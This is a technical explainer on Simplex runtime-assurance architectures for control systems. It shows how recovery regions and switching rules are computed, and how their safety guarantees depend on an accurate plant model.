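# Simplex architecture recovery controllers and the plant models their guarantees depend on

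## The Simplex architecture and its parts

The Simplex architecture is a control system design in which two controllers can run the same machine. One is capable but unverified and normally has command. The other is simpler, and engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe. A third component, also verified, monitors the machine and transfers command to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the design in the 1990s for industrial and defence systems. Aviation engineers consider it a form of runtime assurance (RTA), the practice of monitoring a system in operation and overriding an unverified function when needed.

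The Simplex architecture is attractive because engineers don't have to prove that the unverified controller is safe. A neural network or a large flight-guidance program is usually too complicated for anyone to show that it will never issue a dangerous command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that under runtime assurance the safety proof concerns only the safety mechanism. The proof gets no harder as the unverified controller grows more complex, and nobody has to redo it when that controller changes. They caution that engineers should still have some confidence in the unverified controller to begin with.

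### The parts

The machine under control is the *plant*, for instance a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe its condition at one instant. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The *plant model* is the set of equations and parameter values that engineers use to predict how the plant responds to commands. In its simplest form it is a function

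x⁺ = F(x, u)

where x is the present state, u is the command, and x⁺ is the state one time step later. The model also includes limits on u, because an engine has a maximum thrust and a brake has a maximum force.

The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the safety limits at this moment. That is a weak condition. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour: it has not hit anything, so it is in the safe set, and it is going to crash whatever the driver does. Designers therefore need a smaller set, the *recovery region*: the states from which the recovery controller, acting on the modelled plant, keeps every later state inside the safe set. Both a controller and a model appear in that definition, and a change in either one changes the region. (Readers who turn to the tutorial will find "constraint set" for the safe set and,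 confusingly, "safe set" for the recovery region.)

The Simplex architecture has three components. The *advanced controller* is capable but unverified, and can be a neural network, an optimising program or a person. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, puts a surgical patient in this role, since the patient presses a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump and nobody can verify what the patient will do. The *recovery controller* is verified and can be as simple as full braking for a car, or a roll to wings level and a pull-up for a fighter jet about to hit the ground. The *switching logic* determines which controller commands the plant.

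The components have different names in different fields. The control-theory names below come from Hobbs and colleagues. The computer-science names come from Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, and from the University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The aviation names come from ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

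| Part | Control theory | Computer science | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | primary controller | high-performance-control subsystem | complex function |
| Recovery controller | backup controller, safety controller | high-assurance-control subsystem, fallback subsystem | recovery function |
| Switching logic | boundary monitor and decision logic | safety check and fallback switch logic | safety monitor and RTA switch |

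### One control cycle

A digital controller works in cycles, often many per second. Hobbs and colleagues use a car driving straight at a wall as a running example. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. Suppose the car can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and the recovery controller brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v then takes a distance of v²/2, so while the car is moving towards the wall, its state is in the recovery region whenever v² ≤ 2d. At ten cycles per second, one cycle might go as follows.

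1. Sensors measure the state. The car is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 1.3 m/s.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command: full acceleration.
3. The switching logic enters the measured state and the proposed command into the plant model and computes the state a tenth of a second ahead. The car would be 0.865 m from the wall, at 1.4 m/s.
4. The switching logic checks whether that predicted state lies in the recovery region. Stopping from 1.4 m/s takes 0.98 m, and only 0.865 m would remain, so it does not.
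5. The switching logic discards the proposal and sends the recovery controller's command to the brakes. Had the predicted state been in the region, the proposal would have gone through unchanged.

Braking from 1.3 m/s takes 0.845 m, so the car stops about 15 cm short of the wall. If the switching logic allowed one more cycle of acceleration, the car would hit the wall.

If the car starts inside the recovery region, it never leaves the region and so never reaches the wall. In every cycle, either the advanced controller's proposed command leads to another state inside the region, or the recovery controller acts and keeps the car inside, as the definition of the region guarantees. This holds for any command the advanced controller proposes, including a malicious or random one.

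Engineers usually leave some margin by placing the *trigger threshold*, the limit at which the switching logic hands command to the recovery controller, inside the calculated boundary. They must also decide when to return command to the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if command returns as soon as the violation condition clears, and latched if the recovery controller keeps command until a separate release condition is met, such as the end of a fixed period or an operator's decision.

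### Switching and filtering

In each cycle, a Simplex system sends the plant either the advanced controller's command or the recovery controller's. A second family of runtime assurance methods adjusts the advanced controller's command instead. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, a small optimisation program finds the command closest to the proposed one that still satisfies a safety constraint. Near the wall, such a filter would reduce the acceleration gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would go from full throttle to full braking. The ride is smoother and rapid switching puts less strain on the actuators, but the filter needs more computation. Its safety constraint depends on the plant model, as the Simplex check does, so a wrong model can undermine its guarantee too.

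### Faulty software on a known plant

The Simplex architecture began as a response to the fear of software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that had found a way to raise a factory's yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. It required only a minor change to the control code, but the line manager refused because the technician who wrote the code had left the company and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process, costing thousands of dollars.

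The standard protection against computer failure, running copies of one program on several computers and acting on the majority's output, did not help here. The copies share any design errors, and voting leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. The remedy was to allow programs whose outputs differ, as long as each met the same basic requirements. For example, an aeroplane's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin work differently, but either will keep the passengers alive.

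Sha and colleagues proposed to tell a good controller from a bad one by watching the plant. They assumed that engineers could observe and control the plant's state, sorted its states into operational, hazardous and "mishap" ones, and judged each controller by the transitions the plant went through. They treated the plant as a fixed standard and looked for faults in the software.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented the design to control engineers in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). They examined the control questions it raises and applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing, to let engineers introduce new controllers while the system was running. Sha's paper on the same idea, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes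 a system robust. According to Foo's slide summary of the same title, the paper concludes that reliability depends less on how diverse the software is than on having a simple and reliable core that secures the critical functions.

In his 2008 paper Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose that engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and have a much faster sorting program that they cannot verify. They run the fast program but allow it only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter any, and it must finish before a timer runs out. The system then makes a quick pass over the result and uses it if the list is in order. If the list is not in order, or if the timer has expired, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

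The analogy is a good one, but the sorting system needs no model because a program can check directly whether a list is in order. There is no such check for a steering command. Sha says it may be impossible to determine whether a command from a complex controller is correct. He proposes instead to examine the state that would result if the plant executed the command, reject any command that might lead to instability, and accept the rest without proof that they are correct. Because that state does not exist yet when the check is made, the switching logic needs a plant model to predict it.

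Neither paper treats an error in the recovery controller's plant model as a separate threat. The 1995 report promises protection against faults in modelling, design and implementation, but only those in the new component. If a team designs an advanced controller around a bad plant model, the switching logic can catch the consequences. This protection does not extend to a bad model behind the recovery controller. Sha's 2008 list requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the architecture's own software, that the simple component runs on time, and that it functions correctly despite every fault in the fault model. The list covers a mistaken plant model only if someone includes it in the fault model.

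Sha illustrates the Simplex architecture with the Boeing 777, which he reports has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope. Sha recommends the older laws because they are simple and have been in use for more than 25 years. That record is strong, but it comes from flying 747s, so it doesn't establish how well the laws stabilize a 777, which is a different plant.

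### Learned controllers

Simplex now offers the most to people who build controllers by machine learning, because those controllers are the hardest to verify directly. Hobbs and colleagues list applications of runtime assurance ranging from lane keeping and walking robots to spacecraft collision avoidance, some using switches and others using filters. The newest work proposes using foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots, as the advanced controller.

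Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make Simplex the last line of defence in a research agenda for learning-enabled cars, drones and robots. Their advanced controller may include everything from neural perception through reasoning and planning to low-level control. Their recovery controller might brake, hover, abort a landing or limit the speed. They use the term shielding for rejecting or modifying a single action that would leave the permitted region. When the assumptions behind the advanced controller no longer hold, the system switches to the recovery controller. They say this design separates "capability" from "authority", because however capable the learned controller is, its commands reach the plant only while the monitored conditions hold.

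Zheng and colleagues propose a research programme and report no new experiment, so their paper shows what researchers want from Simplex but does not test how well it works. Their proposal also assumes that the switching logic has accurate information about the state, which the factory engineers of 1995 could mostly take for granted. In the car example, sensors simply reported distance and speed, but in the systems that Zheng and colleagues describe, some of this information may come from neural perception. They warn that if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct about a world that does not exist. Even a perfect plant model would not correct this error, because the error is in the state information.

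Errors in the plant model are the older and more basic difficulty, and they arise even with perfect sensors. Zheng and colleagues accept that formal verification is always relative to models, specifications and assumptions that engineers fix at design time. Hobbs and colleagues say that real systems generally deviate from their models and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantees. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha himself write that Simplex handles software failures efficiently but may not function correctly after a physical failure, because the failure can change the plant's dynamics so that the original design no longer fits.

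In the car example, the calculation shows that full braking stops the car from every state in the recovery region, assuming the brakes deliver a deceleration of 1 m/s². The same figure determines the boundary that the switching logic checks in every cycle, but no step of the cycle compares it with the car's actual braking. Engineers have therefore verified the recovery controller only against a model that assumes this deceleration.

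## The recovery region and how it is computed

One line of algebra gave the whole recovery region for the car driving at a wall, but this doesn't work for most plants. An aircraft has many state variables, and its recovery controller is usually a feedback law, which issues a different command in each state, so nobody can write down the region's boundary by inspection. Engineers instead compute the region, or more often a part of it that they can prove correct.

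Write κ(x) for the command that the recovery controller issues in state x. On the modelled plant, each state then leads to the next by

x⁺ = F(x, κ(x))

In this notation, the recovery region is the set of starting states from which every state in this sequence, including the first, lies in the safe set, with no time limit. Yang, Islam and colleagues explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the time a recovery controller needs to overcome the plant's momentum towards unsafe states cannot, in general, be bounded. The region is also an *invariant set*, which means the modelled plant never leaves it once inside. If a whole sequence lies in the safe set, so does the part that starts at any later state, and that later state is therefore in the region too.

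It is easy to confuse the recovery region with three other sets, and a small example helps to keep them apart. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a buffer 1 m from the middle on either side. Let x1 be its position in metres, x2 its velocity in metres per second and u the commanded acceleration. With a prime for the rate of change, the plant model and the recovery controller are

x1' = x2,  x2' = u,  u = −2x1 − 3x2

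The *safe set* is |x1| ≤ 1, at any speed.

The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the controller eventually brings the plant to rest at its target. For the cart, this includes every state, but the path back to the target may not be safe. If the cart passes the middle at 8 m/s, it needs to travel out to 2 m before it can return, so it would hit the buffer at 1 m.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the system safe. It depends on the model and the actuator's limits but not on a particular controller. For the car, the recovery region is the same as the kernel, because no controller can do better than full braking. The cart's linear controller brakes more gently than it could, so its recovery region is smaller than the kernel.

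### Lyapunov ellipsoids

The oldest method is to search for a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like function of the state that decreases whenever the recovery controller is in command. Seto and Sha's 1999 report on an inverted pendulum, written for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, takes this approach. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers have used the method for Simplex designs as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16.

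The designer first approximates the plant by a linear model, x' = Ax + Bu, and chooses a linear recovery controller, u = Kx. The candidate function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the resting point. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. If V always decreases, the state can't get out of the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid must also fit inside the safe set, and the controller must never need more than the actuator can deliver while the state is inside. Those requirements become three conditions on the unknown K and P, where "< 0" means that the matrix M on the left makes xᵀMx negative for every x except zero:

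1. Decrease: (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) < 0.
2. State limits: aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1, for each limit of the form |aᵀx| ≤ 1.
3. Actuator limit: KP⁻¹Kᵀ ≤ u_max², for a limit |u| ≤ u_max.

The decrease condition is awkward to solve because it multiplies the unknowns P and K together. Designers therefore substitute W = P⁻¹ and Z = KW, which turns the condition into AW + WAᵀ + BZ + ZᵀBᵀ < 0. This is linear in W and Z, and a standard identity, the Schur complement, makes the actuator limit linear too. Software can efficiently solve the resulting *linear matrix inequalities* and search for the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them all.

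The first condition depends on the plant model through A and B. The second contains only the safety limits, which the designer chooses. The third also relies on an assumption about the plant, that the real actuator can push as hard as u_max.

For the cart, K is already fixed, so it is enough to set the left side of the first condition equal to −Q, choose Q = I (the identity matrix) and solve for P:

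P = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

V = 1.25x1² + 0.5x1x2 + 0.25x2²

To check that V decreases, differentiate it and put in the plant model, x1' = x2 and x2' = u:

V' = 2.5x1x2 + 0.5x2² + 0.5x1u + 0.5x2u

Replacing u with −2x1 − 3x2 cancels the mixed terms and leaves V' = −x1² − x2², which is negative except when the cart is at rest in the middle. The proof depends on the substitution x2' = u, which is valid only if the cart accelerates exactly as commanded.

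The inverse of P is [[1, −1], [−1, 5]]. Its top left entry is 1, so the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1 keeps |x1| within √1 = 1 m, as the buffers require. KP⁻¹Kᵀ is 37, so the largest acceleration the controller commands in the ellipse is √37, or about 6.08 m/s², which the actuator must be able to deliver. If the actuator were rated for only 3 m/s², the designer would have to shrink the ellipse to xᵀPx ≤ 9/37, which keeps the cart within about 0.49 m of the middle.

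An ellipse usually covers only part of the recovery region. For example, a cart at rest at 0.95 m is outside this ellipse (V is about 1.13), although the controller would bring it straight back without letting it get any closer to the buffer.

Abdi and colleagues list nine assumptions about the faults that their own Simplex design handles, including read-only storage for the software, verified safety tasks and sensor readings that faults do not alter. They do not list the assumption that A and B describe the plant. The omission is reasonable in a paper about restarting computers after software faults, but the recoverable states in the paper's background section still depend on A and B.

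### Recovery by a deadline

An ordinary Lyapunov ellipsoid guarantees safety and eventual return, but a designer who wants to know how long the return takes has to work that out afterwards. For the cart, V is at most about 1.31 times x1² + x2², so V falls by at least 53% every second.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, February 2026) makes recovery time a design requirement. Its method starts from a safe operating region and, inside it, a preferred region where the advanced controller normally works. When the state leaves the preferred region, the recovery controller must bring it back within a deadline while keeping it in the safe region.

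The deadline becomes a rate of decrease. Let r be the distance from the resting point to the nearest edge of the preferred region, R the distance to the farthest edge of the safe region, and N the number of control cycles before the deadline. If V loses a fraction α in each cycle, (1 − α)^N of it remains at the end. V grows with the square of distance, so the worst case requires (1 − α)^N = (r/R)², which gives

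α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/N)

The first matrix condition now requires V to fall by at least this fraction per cycle, and the solver searches for the largest ellipsoid inside the safe region that satisfies the condition. Adhikary and Dey repeat the calculation for several cycle lengths. The system can then switch to a slower recovery controller at run time when processor time is short, provided the current state is in that controller's ellipsoid.

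In their simulations, shorter deadlines allowed controllers at fewer cycle lengths. For aircraft pitch control, a 2.5-second deadline allowed nine cycle lengths, from 20 to 300 milliseconds, while a one-second deadline allowed five, none longer than 120 milliseconds. For an inverted pendulum, shortening the deadline from 2.5 to 2 seconds reduced the number from eight to three, and at one second the ellipsoids were too small to use.

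Adhikary and Dey state their guarantee for any state in the safe region outside the preferred region, but they prove safety only for an ellipsoid inside a box, so the proof does not cover the box's corners.

The dependence on the model matters more for a timed guarantee, which can fail in an extra way. If the real actuator is weaker than B implies, V may still decrease, but by less than α per cycle, and the plant then stays safe but recovers late. Adhikary and Dey warn that wear and other modelling errors undermine controllers designed for a nominal model, but they derive their own recovery controllers from a linearised model, and the monitor in their architecture predicts the next state from a nominal one. They tested the controllers in simulations of linearised plants and leave nonlinear plants and real-world demonstrations to future work.

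### Barrier certificates

Ellipsoids suit plants that behave almost linearly around one resting point. Many plants instead switch between different sets of equations, for example when a pump turns on or a gearbox changes gear. Engineers call such a plant a hybrid system and each of its regimes a mode.

For these plants Yang and colleagues use a *barrier certificate*, a function B(x) whose zero level separates states that the recovery controller can save from states that it may not be able to save. Within one mode, B must satisfy

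1. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
2. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
3. (∂B/∂x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state x in the mode and every disturbance d in an allowed set D.

Here f describes the modelled plant with the recovery controller in command. If B starts at or below zero and never increases, it never becomes positive, so the state never becomes unsafe. For plants with several modes, a fourth condition ensures that a jump between modes can't carry the state across the barrier.

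The third condition depends on the plant model through f and D, and the fourth depends on it through the description of the jumps. For the cart, B(x) = xᵀPx − 1 satisfies the first three conditions, so the ellipse is a special case. The method is more general because it doesn't require the state to move towards a resting point. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the water level in a tank keeps rising and falling within a range. The level has no equilibrium to converge to, so a Lyapunov function can't prove convergence, but a barrier certificate can still prove that the level stays within its limits.

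Designers find B by searching over polynomials. A computer can't try every state to confirm that a polynomial is never negative, so the search requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares, a stronger condition that a computer can check. Yang and colleagues ran the search in SOSTOOLS, a MATLAB toolbox that occasionally returns wrong answers because of numerical error. They therefore passed each candidate to Z3, an automated logic solver, which searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If Z3 finds one, the designer adjusts the settings and starts again.

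The Z3 check removes a whole class of mistakes, but it covers only the algebra. In the tank model, the closed tank leaks at exactly 0.1 units of level per unit of time, and the disturbance is zero. Z3 uses the same figures, so it can't produce a counterexample in which the tank leaks faster. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware.

### Reachability

Reachability analysis works forwards from a set of starting states. Take a small box X₀ of states and apply the model to all of them at once:

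X₁ = all states F(x, κ(x)) with x in X₀

Repeating the step gives X₂, X₃ and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, and one of them fits inside a region already known to be invariant, then every state in the original box is recoverable. Every step uses the plant model.

When the analysis is done offline, it covers the state space with boxes and stores the result for each. Its main advantage is that it handles nonlinear and hybrid plants. Yang and colleagues list its drawbacks. The number of boxes tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The software generally can't compute the sets exactly, so it encloses each in a somewhat larger set, and the excess accumulates from step to step. Over an unlimited time horizon, the calculation often diverges even when the true set stays small. The resulting recovery region omits many recoverable states, so the system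 switches to the recovery controller more often than it needs to.

The enclosures are conservative only with respect to the model F. Their extra width comes from the approximation and is not sized to cover the difference between the model and the plant. Engineers can allow for that difference, as *Robustness of Safety for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) does by computing reachable sets for linear systems with uncertain equations.

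A running system needs to know only whether it can recover from its current state, which is a much smaller problem than computing the whole recovery region. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) combines offline analysis with a reachability calculation fast enough to run during operation. Abdi and colleagues describe a similar check, which assumes that the advanced controller keeps command for one more control interval and that the recovery controller then takes over. The advanced controller may continue only if no reachable state breaks a safety limit.

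Suppose the cart's actuator is limited to the 6.08 m/s² that the ellipse needs, and the cart passes the middle at 3 m/s. V is 2.25, so the state is well outside the ellipse, and a system that relied on the ellipse alone could not count it as recoverable. In a simulation on the model, the recovery controller first commands 9 m/s² of braking, but the actuator delivers only 6.08. As the cart slows, the command drops below the limit after about 0.2 seconds, and the cart enters the ellipse after about half a second, roughly 0.8 m from the middle. The Lyapunov proof applies from there, so the original state was recoverable.

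Johnson and colleagues found that the verifiable region for an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator was more than twice as large as under the earlier approach. They also ran the calculation on ARM processors and small Atmel AVR microcontrollers, and report that this was the first demonstration of real-time reachability for hybrid systems on embedded hardware.

### Simulating the recovery at each step

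The methods so far require someone to verify the recovery controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) drops that requirement. Both controllers can be unverified, even neural networks, because the switching logic checks a complete recovery plan before it allows any new command.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
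2. The recovery controller produces a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and ends somewhere safe.
3. The switching logic applies the sequence to the plant model. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old sequence stays.
4. The switching logic sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and keeps the rest for the next cycle.

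A sequence passes only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning the modelled plant stays within the limits while executing the sequence and while repeating the last command forever afterward. A simulation can't run forever, so the sequence has to end in a condition that engineers can prove safe by other means. For example, a car can pull over and stop, a drone can land, and fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles that don't cross.

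The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe command sequence, and the switching logic replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. After the plant executes the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, so the system always has a safe plan. The proof doesn't depend on any property of either controller. It would also hold for a switching logic that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that controllers that perform well keep full command. In their case study with F-16s, neural networks flying the aircraft without the checks caused a collision. With the checks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

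The plant model is a function f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance from a set W that the designers choose. The simulation in step 3 uses this model, and so does the induction, where "the new state" must be one that f allows for some w in W. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks need an accurate model, but they "do not view it as overly burdensome" because conventional offline design needs one too.

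A stored list of commands is more sensitive to a poor model than a feedback law is. If the cart is again moving at 3 m/s and W contains no disturbances, one acceptable plan is to brake at 6.08 m/s² for 0.49 seconds and then command zero acceleration forever. In the model, the cart stops at 0.74 m and stays there. If the real actuator were one per cent weaker, the cart would still be rolling at 0.03 m/s when the braking ended, and it would reach the buffer about eight seconds later unless the switching logic had accepted a new plan by then. The feedback law u = −2x1 − 3x2 would pull the cart back. Designers who had anticipated this error and allowed for it in W would have rejected the plan at the start.

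### A larger region from the same model

With the actuator limit at 6.08 m/s², the cart's sets can be compared directly by the maximum speed each allows as the cart passes the middle of the track.

| Set | Highest speed at x1 = 0 |
|---|---|
| Safe set | no limit |
| Largest set any controller could save | 3.49 m/s |
| Recovery region, computed exactly | 3.37 m/s |
| Lyapunov ellipse | 2.00 m/s |

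The 3.49 figure comes from requiring full braking to stop the cart within 1 m. The 3.37 figure comes from simulating the recovery controller on the model and finding the starting speed from which the cart turns round exactly at the buffer.

Better computation alone thus raises the permitted speed by nearly 70%, which gives the advanced controller more freedom, but it also removes a margin that the cruder method left by accident. A cart that starts inside the ellipse and moves outwards always turns round by 0.89 m, which leaves 11 cm to spare. At 3.37 m/s there is no room to spare, and even a slightly weaker actuator would put the cart into the buffer. Nobody should rely on an accidental margin, since nobody chose its size, but a team that replaces an ellipse with a more exact calculation should know that it is giving up that margin and now needs a more accurate model.

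Online calculation has the advantage of starting from a fresh measurement in every cycle, so prediction errors don't build up from one cycle to the next. The same measurement could also expose a bad model, because a plant outside the set of states predicted one cycle earlier has done something the model rules out. The switching logic has both the measurement and the prediction, but neither the algorithm of Yang and colleagues nor that of Mehmood and colleagues compares them.

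## The switching rule and the premises of its safety proof

The switching logic decides only once per control cycle, so in addition to the recovery region, its rule has to consider every state the plant could reach before the next decision.

### The forward rule

Let R be the recovery region and T the time between decisions. Let P(x, u) be the set of states that the plant model allows during the next T seconds if the plant starts in state x and executes the command u. The *forward rule*, which transfers command from the advanced controller to the recovery controller, is

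hand over if any state in P(x, u) lies outside R

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly more permissive definition, which requires a handover if the plant could become unsafe at any time during the period or could be outside the recovery region at the end. The plant can therefore leave the region briefly without a handover, provided it stays safe and returns in time. Any rule that triggers in at least these cases is safe, so designers can replace an exact calculation with a cruder one as long as its errors only cause early handovers.

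A rule that checks only for collisions can trigger too late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design for autonomous vehicles that computes the reachable states online over a short horizon and switches to the recovery controller if they overlap with an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable states. This test compares the predicted states with the safe set, so the horizon must be long enough for the recovery controller to avoid the collision. With a horizon of one cycle, the car that is 1 m from the wall at 1.3 m/s would pass the test with full acceleration as the proposed command, and a tenth of a second later braking could no longer prevent a collision.

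### Shrinking the region

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to apply the forward rule. The switching logic can simulate one step if the model is deterministic, or compute a reachable set if the model includes disturbances. A common shortcut is to shrink the region in advance by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by T, and hand over control whenever the current state is outside the smaller region.

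For the car, T is 0.1 seconds. In that time it can gain at most 0.1 m/s and travel at most 0.1v + 0.005 m. It must still be able to stop from the higher speed in the distance that remains, which gives

d ≥ v²/2 + 0.2v + 0.01

At 1.3 m/s, the trigger threshold is therefore 1.115 m from the wall, while the boundary of the recovery region is at 0.845 m. The shortcut takes little computation, but it ignores the proposed command. If the car is 1 m from the wall and the advanced controller proposes to coast, the shortcut would switch to the recovery controller, even though a check by simulation would allow the command, because 0.87 m would remain and the car needs 0.845 m to stop.

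*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes the region by a function h that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. The recovery controller takes over when h falls below a threshold λ, equal to T times the fastest rate at which h can fall in the current state. For the car, h = d − v²/2, which falls at a rate of up to 2v, so λ is 0.26 at 1.3 m/s. If the car is 1.11 m from the wall at that speed, h is 0.265 and the advanced controller keeps command. After one cycle of full acceleration, the car is 0.975 m from the wall but needs 0.98 m to stop. It hits the wall because the maximum rate increased during the cycle, so designers have to take the maximum over the whole period.

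Damare and colleagues allow for this by predicting h at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion, subtracting an upper bound on the expansion's error, and handing over control if the result is zero or less. In the car example, the second-order term subtracts another 0.01, which makes the predicted value −0.005 and triggers the handover. The error bound is valid only while every state variable stays within its operating limits, so they also hand over control if any variable is close enough to a limit to cross it within one period. All these margins are calculated from the plant model's derivatives.

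The safety proof has a small gap. It uses the predicted value at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, which fails if h dips below zero and recovers before the next decision. Checking the lowest predicted value over the period would close the gap.

Delays increase the required margin. If a sensor reading is δs seconds old and a command needs δa seconds to take effect, the prediction has to cover T + δs + δa. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, the car's threshold at 1.3 m/s moves from 1.115 m to 1.405 m. Starting the recovery controller can also take time if it runs on another computer. The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* has a four-millisecond control cycle but takes up to five milliseconds to detect a failed unit, activate the fallback on a second unit and restore its internal state, so a prediction that covered only one cycle would be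 too short.

### The premises and the proof

The safety proof for the forward rule has six premises.

1. The plant starts in R. (Uses the plant model, because engineers compute R from it.)
2. P(x, u) contains every state that the plant passes through before the next decision. (Uses the plant model, because the switching logic computes P from it.)
3. While the recovery controller has command, a plant that is in R stays in R, and every state in R is safe. (Uses the plant model, because engineers verify this on the model.)
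4. The measured state is the plant's true state.
5. The switching logic decides on time, and the plant carries out the chosen command on time.
6. The plant behaves as modelled. (This is the accuracy of the plant model itself.)

The proof is by induction over control cycles. At the first decision, the plant is in R by premise 1. Suppose it is in R at some later decision.

If the switching logic accepts the advanced controller's command u, then P(x, u) lies inside R. Because the prediction started from the true state (premise 4) and the plant executes u until the next decision (premise 5), the plant's state stays inside P(x, u) until then (premise 2), and therefore inside R.

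If the recovery controller is in control, it calculates its command from the true state (premise 4), and the plant executes that command on time (premise 5). The plant therefore stays in R (premise 3).

The plant is therefore still in R at the next decision, whichever controller is in command. By induction, it never leaves R and so never becomes unsafe.

The proof applies to a real machine only because of premise 6, although that premise doesn't appear in these steps. To check premises 2 and 3 directly, engineers would have to run the plant from every state in the region, including the most dangerous ones. Instead, they check both premises on the model and rely on premise 6 to apply the results to the plant.

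Published theorems tend to state only some of these premises. Damare and colleagues' theorem has one explicit condition, that the system starts in a recoverable state. It also assumes that the plant obeys the model, but a reader could easily miss this because the assumption is contained in their definition of a reachable state, which they derive from the model's equations.

A recent experiment shows how much the safety guarantee depends on premise 6. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They first simulated it with the same equations they had used to compute the recovery regions. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds, and the switching logic predicted only one cycle ahead. The largest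 deviation was 0.982 m, which is within the limit, as expected from the theory. On the physical robot, the same one-cycle prediction led to violations in every configuration.

### One model, three uses

Engineers use the plant model to design the recovery controller and to compute its recovery region. The switching logic uses the same model to predict the next state. In the ellipsoid method, a single optimisation can produce both the controller and the region.

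One error in the model can therefore make several premises false. If the cart's actuator is much weaker than the model assumes, the controller's gains are too low for the real cart. If the shortfall is large enough, the cart can leave the ellipse while the recovery controller is in command, so premise 3 is false. Any prediction that includes braking is too optimistic, so premise 2 can be false as well. Premise 1 is still literally true, because the cart starts inside the calculated region, but starting there no longer means that the controller can save it.

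The region is too large and the predicted braking too strong, and each error delays the handover further. An engineer might notice a disagreement if the region and the prediction came from independently developed models, but because they share a plant model, they agree even when they are wrong. The shared model thus reintroduces the weakness that Sha and colleagues saw in voting among identical programs.

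In a group of machines, the proof can depend on other plants too. Mehmood and colleagues' distributed design gives each robot its own switching logic and prevents collisions between neighbours. Their recovery region for a pair of robots requires

distance − (Δv)²/(4a) ≥ d_min

where Δv is the speed at which the robots approach each other, a is each robot's maximum deceleration and d_min is the smallest safe distance. The factor of 4 assumes that both robots brake at a. If one has weak brakes, the region is wrong for its neighbour as well, even if the neighbour's own brakes work perfectly.

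### Computer and sensor faults

Researchers have done a good deal of work on premise 5. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design offers no protection if an operating system fault crashes the recovery controller or the switching logic. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) addressed this in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* with a joint hardware and software design that also covers faults in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor.

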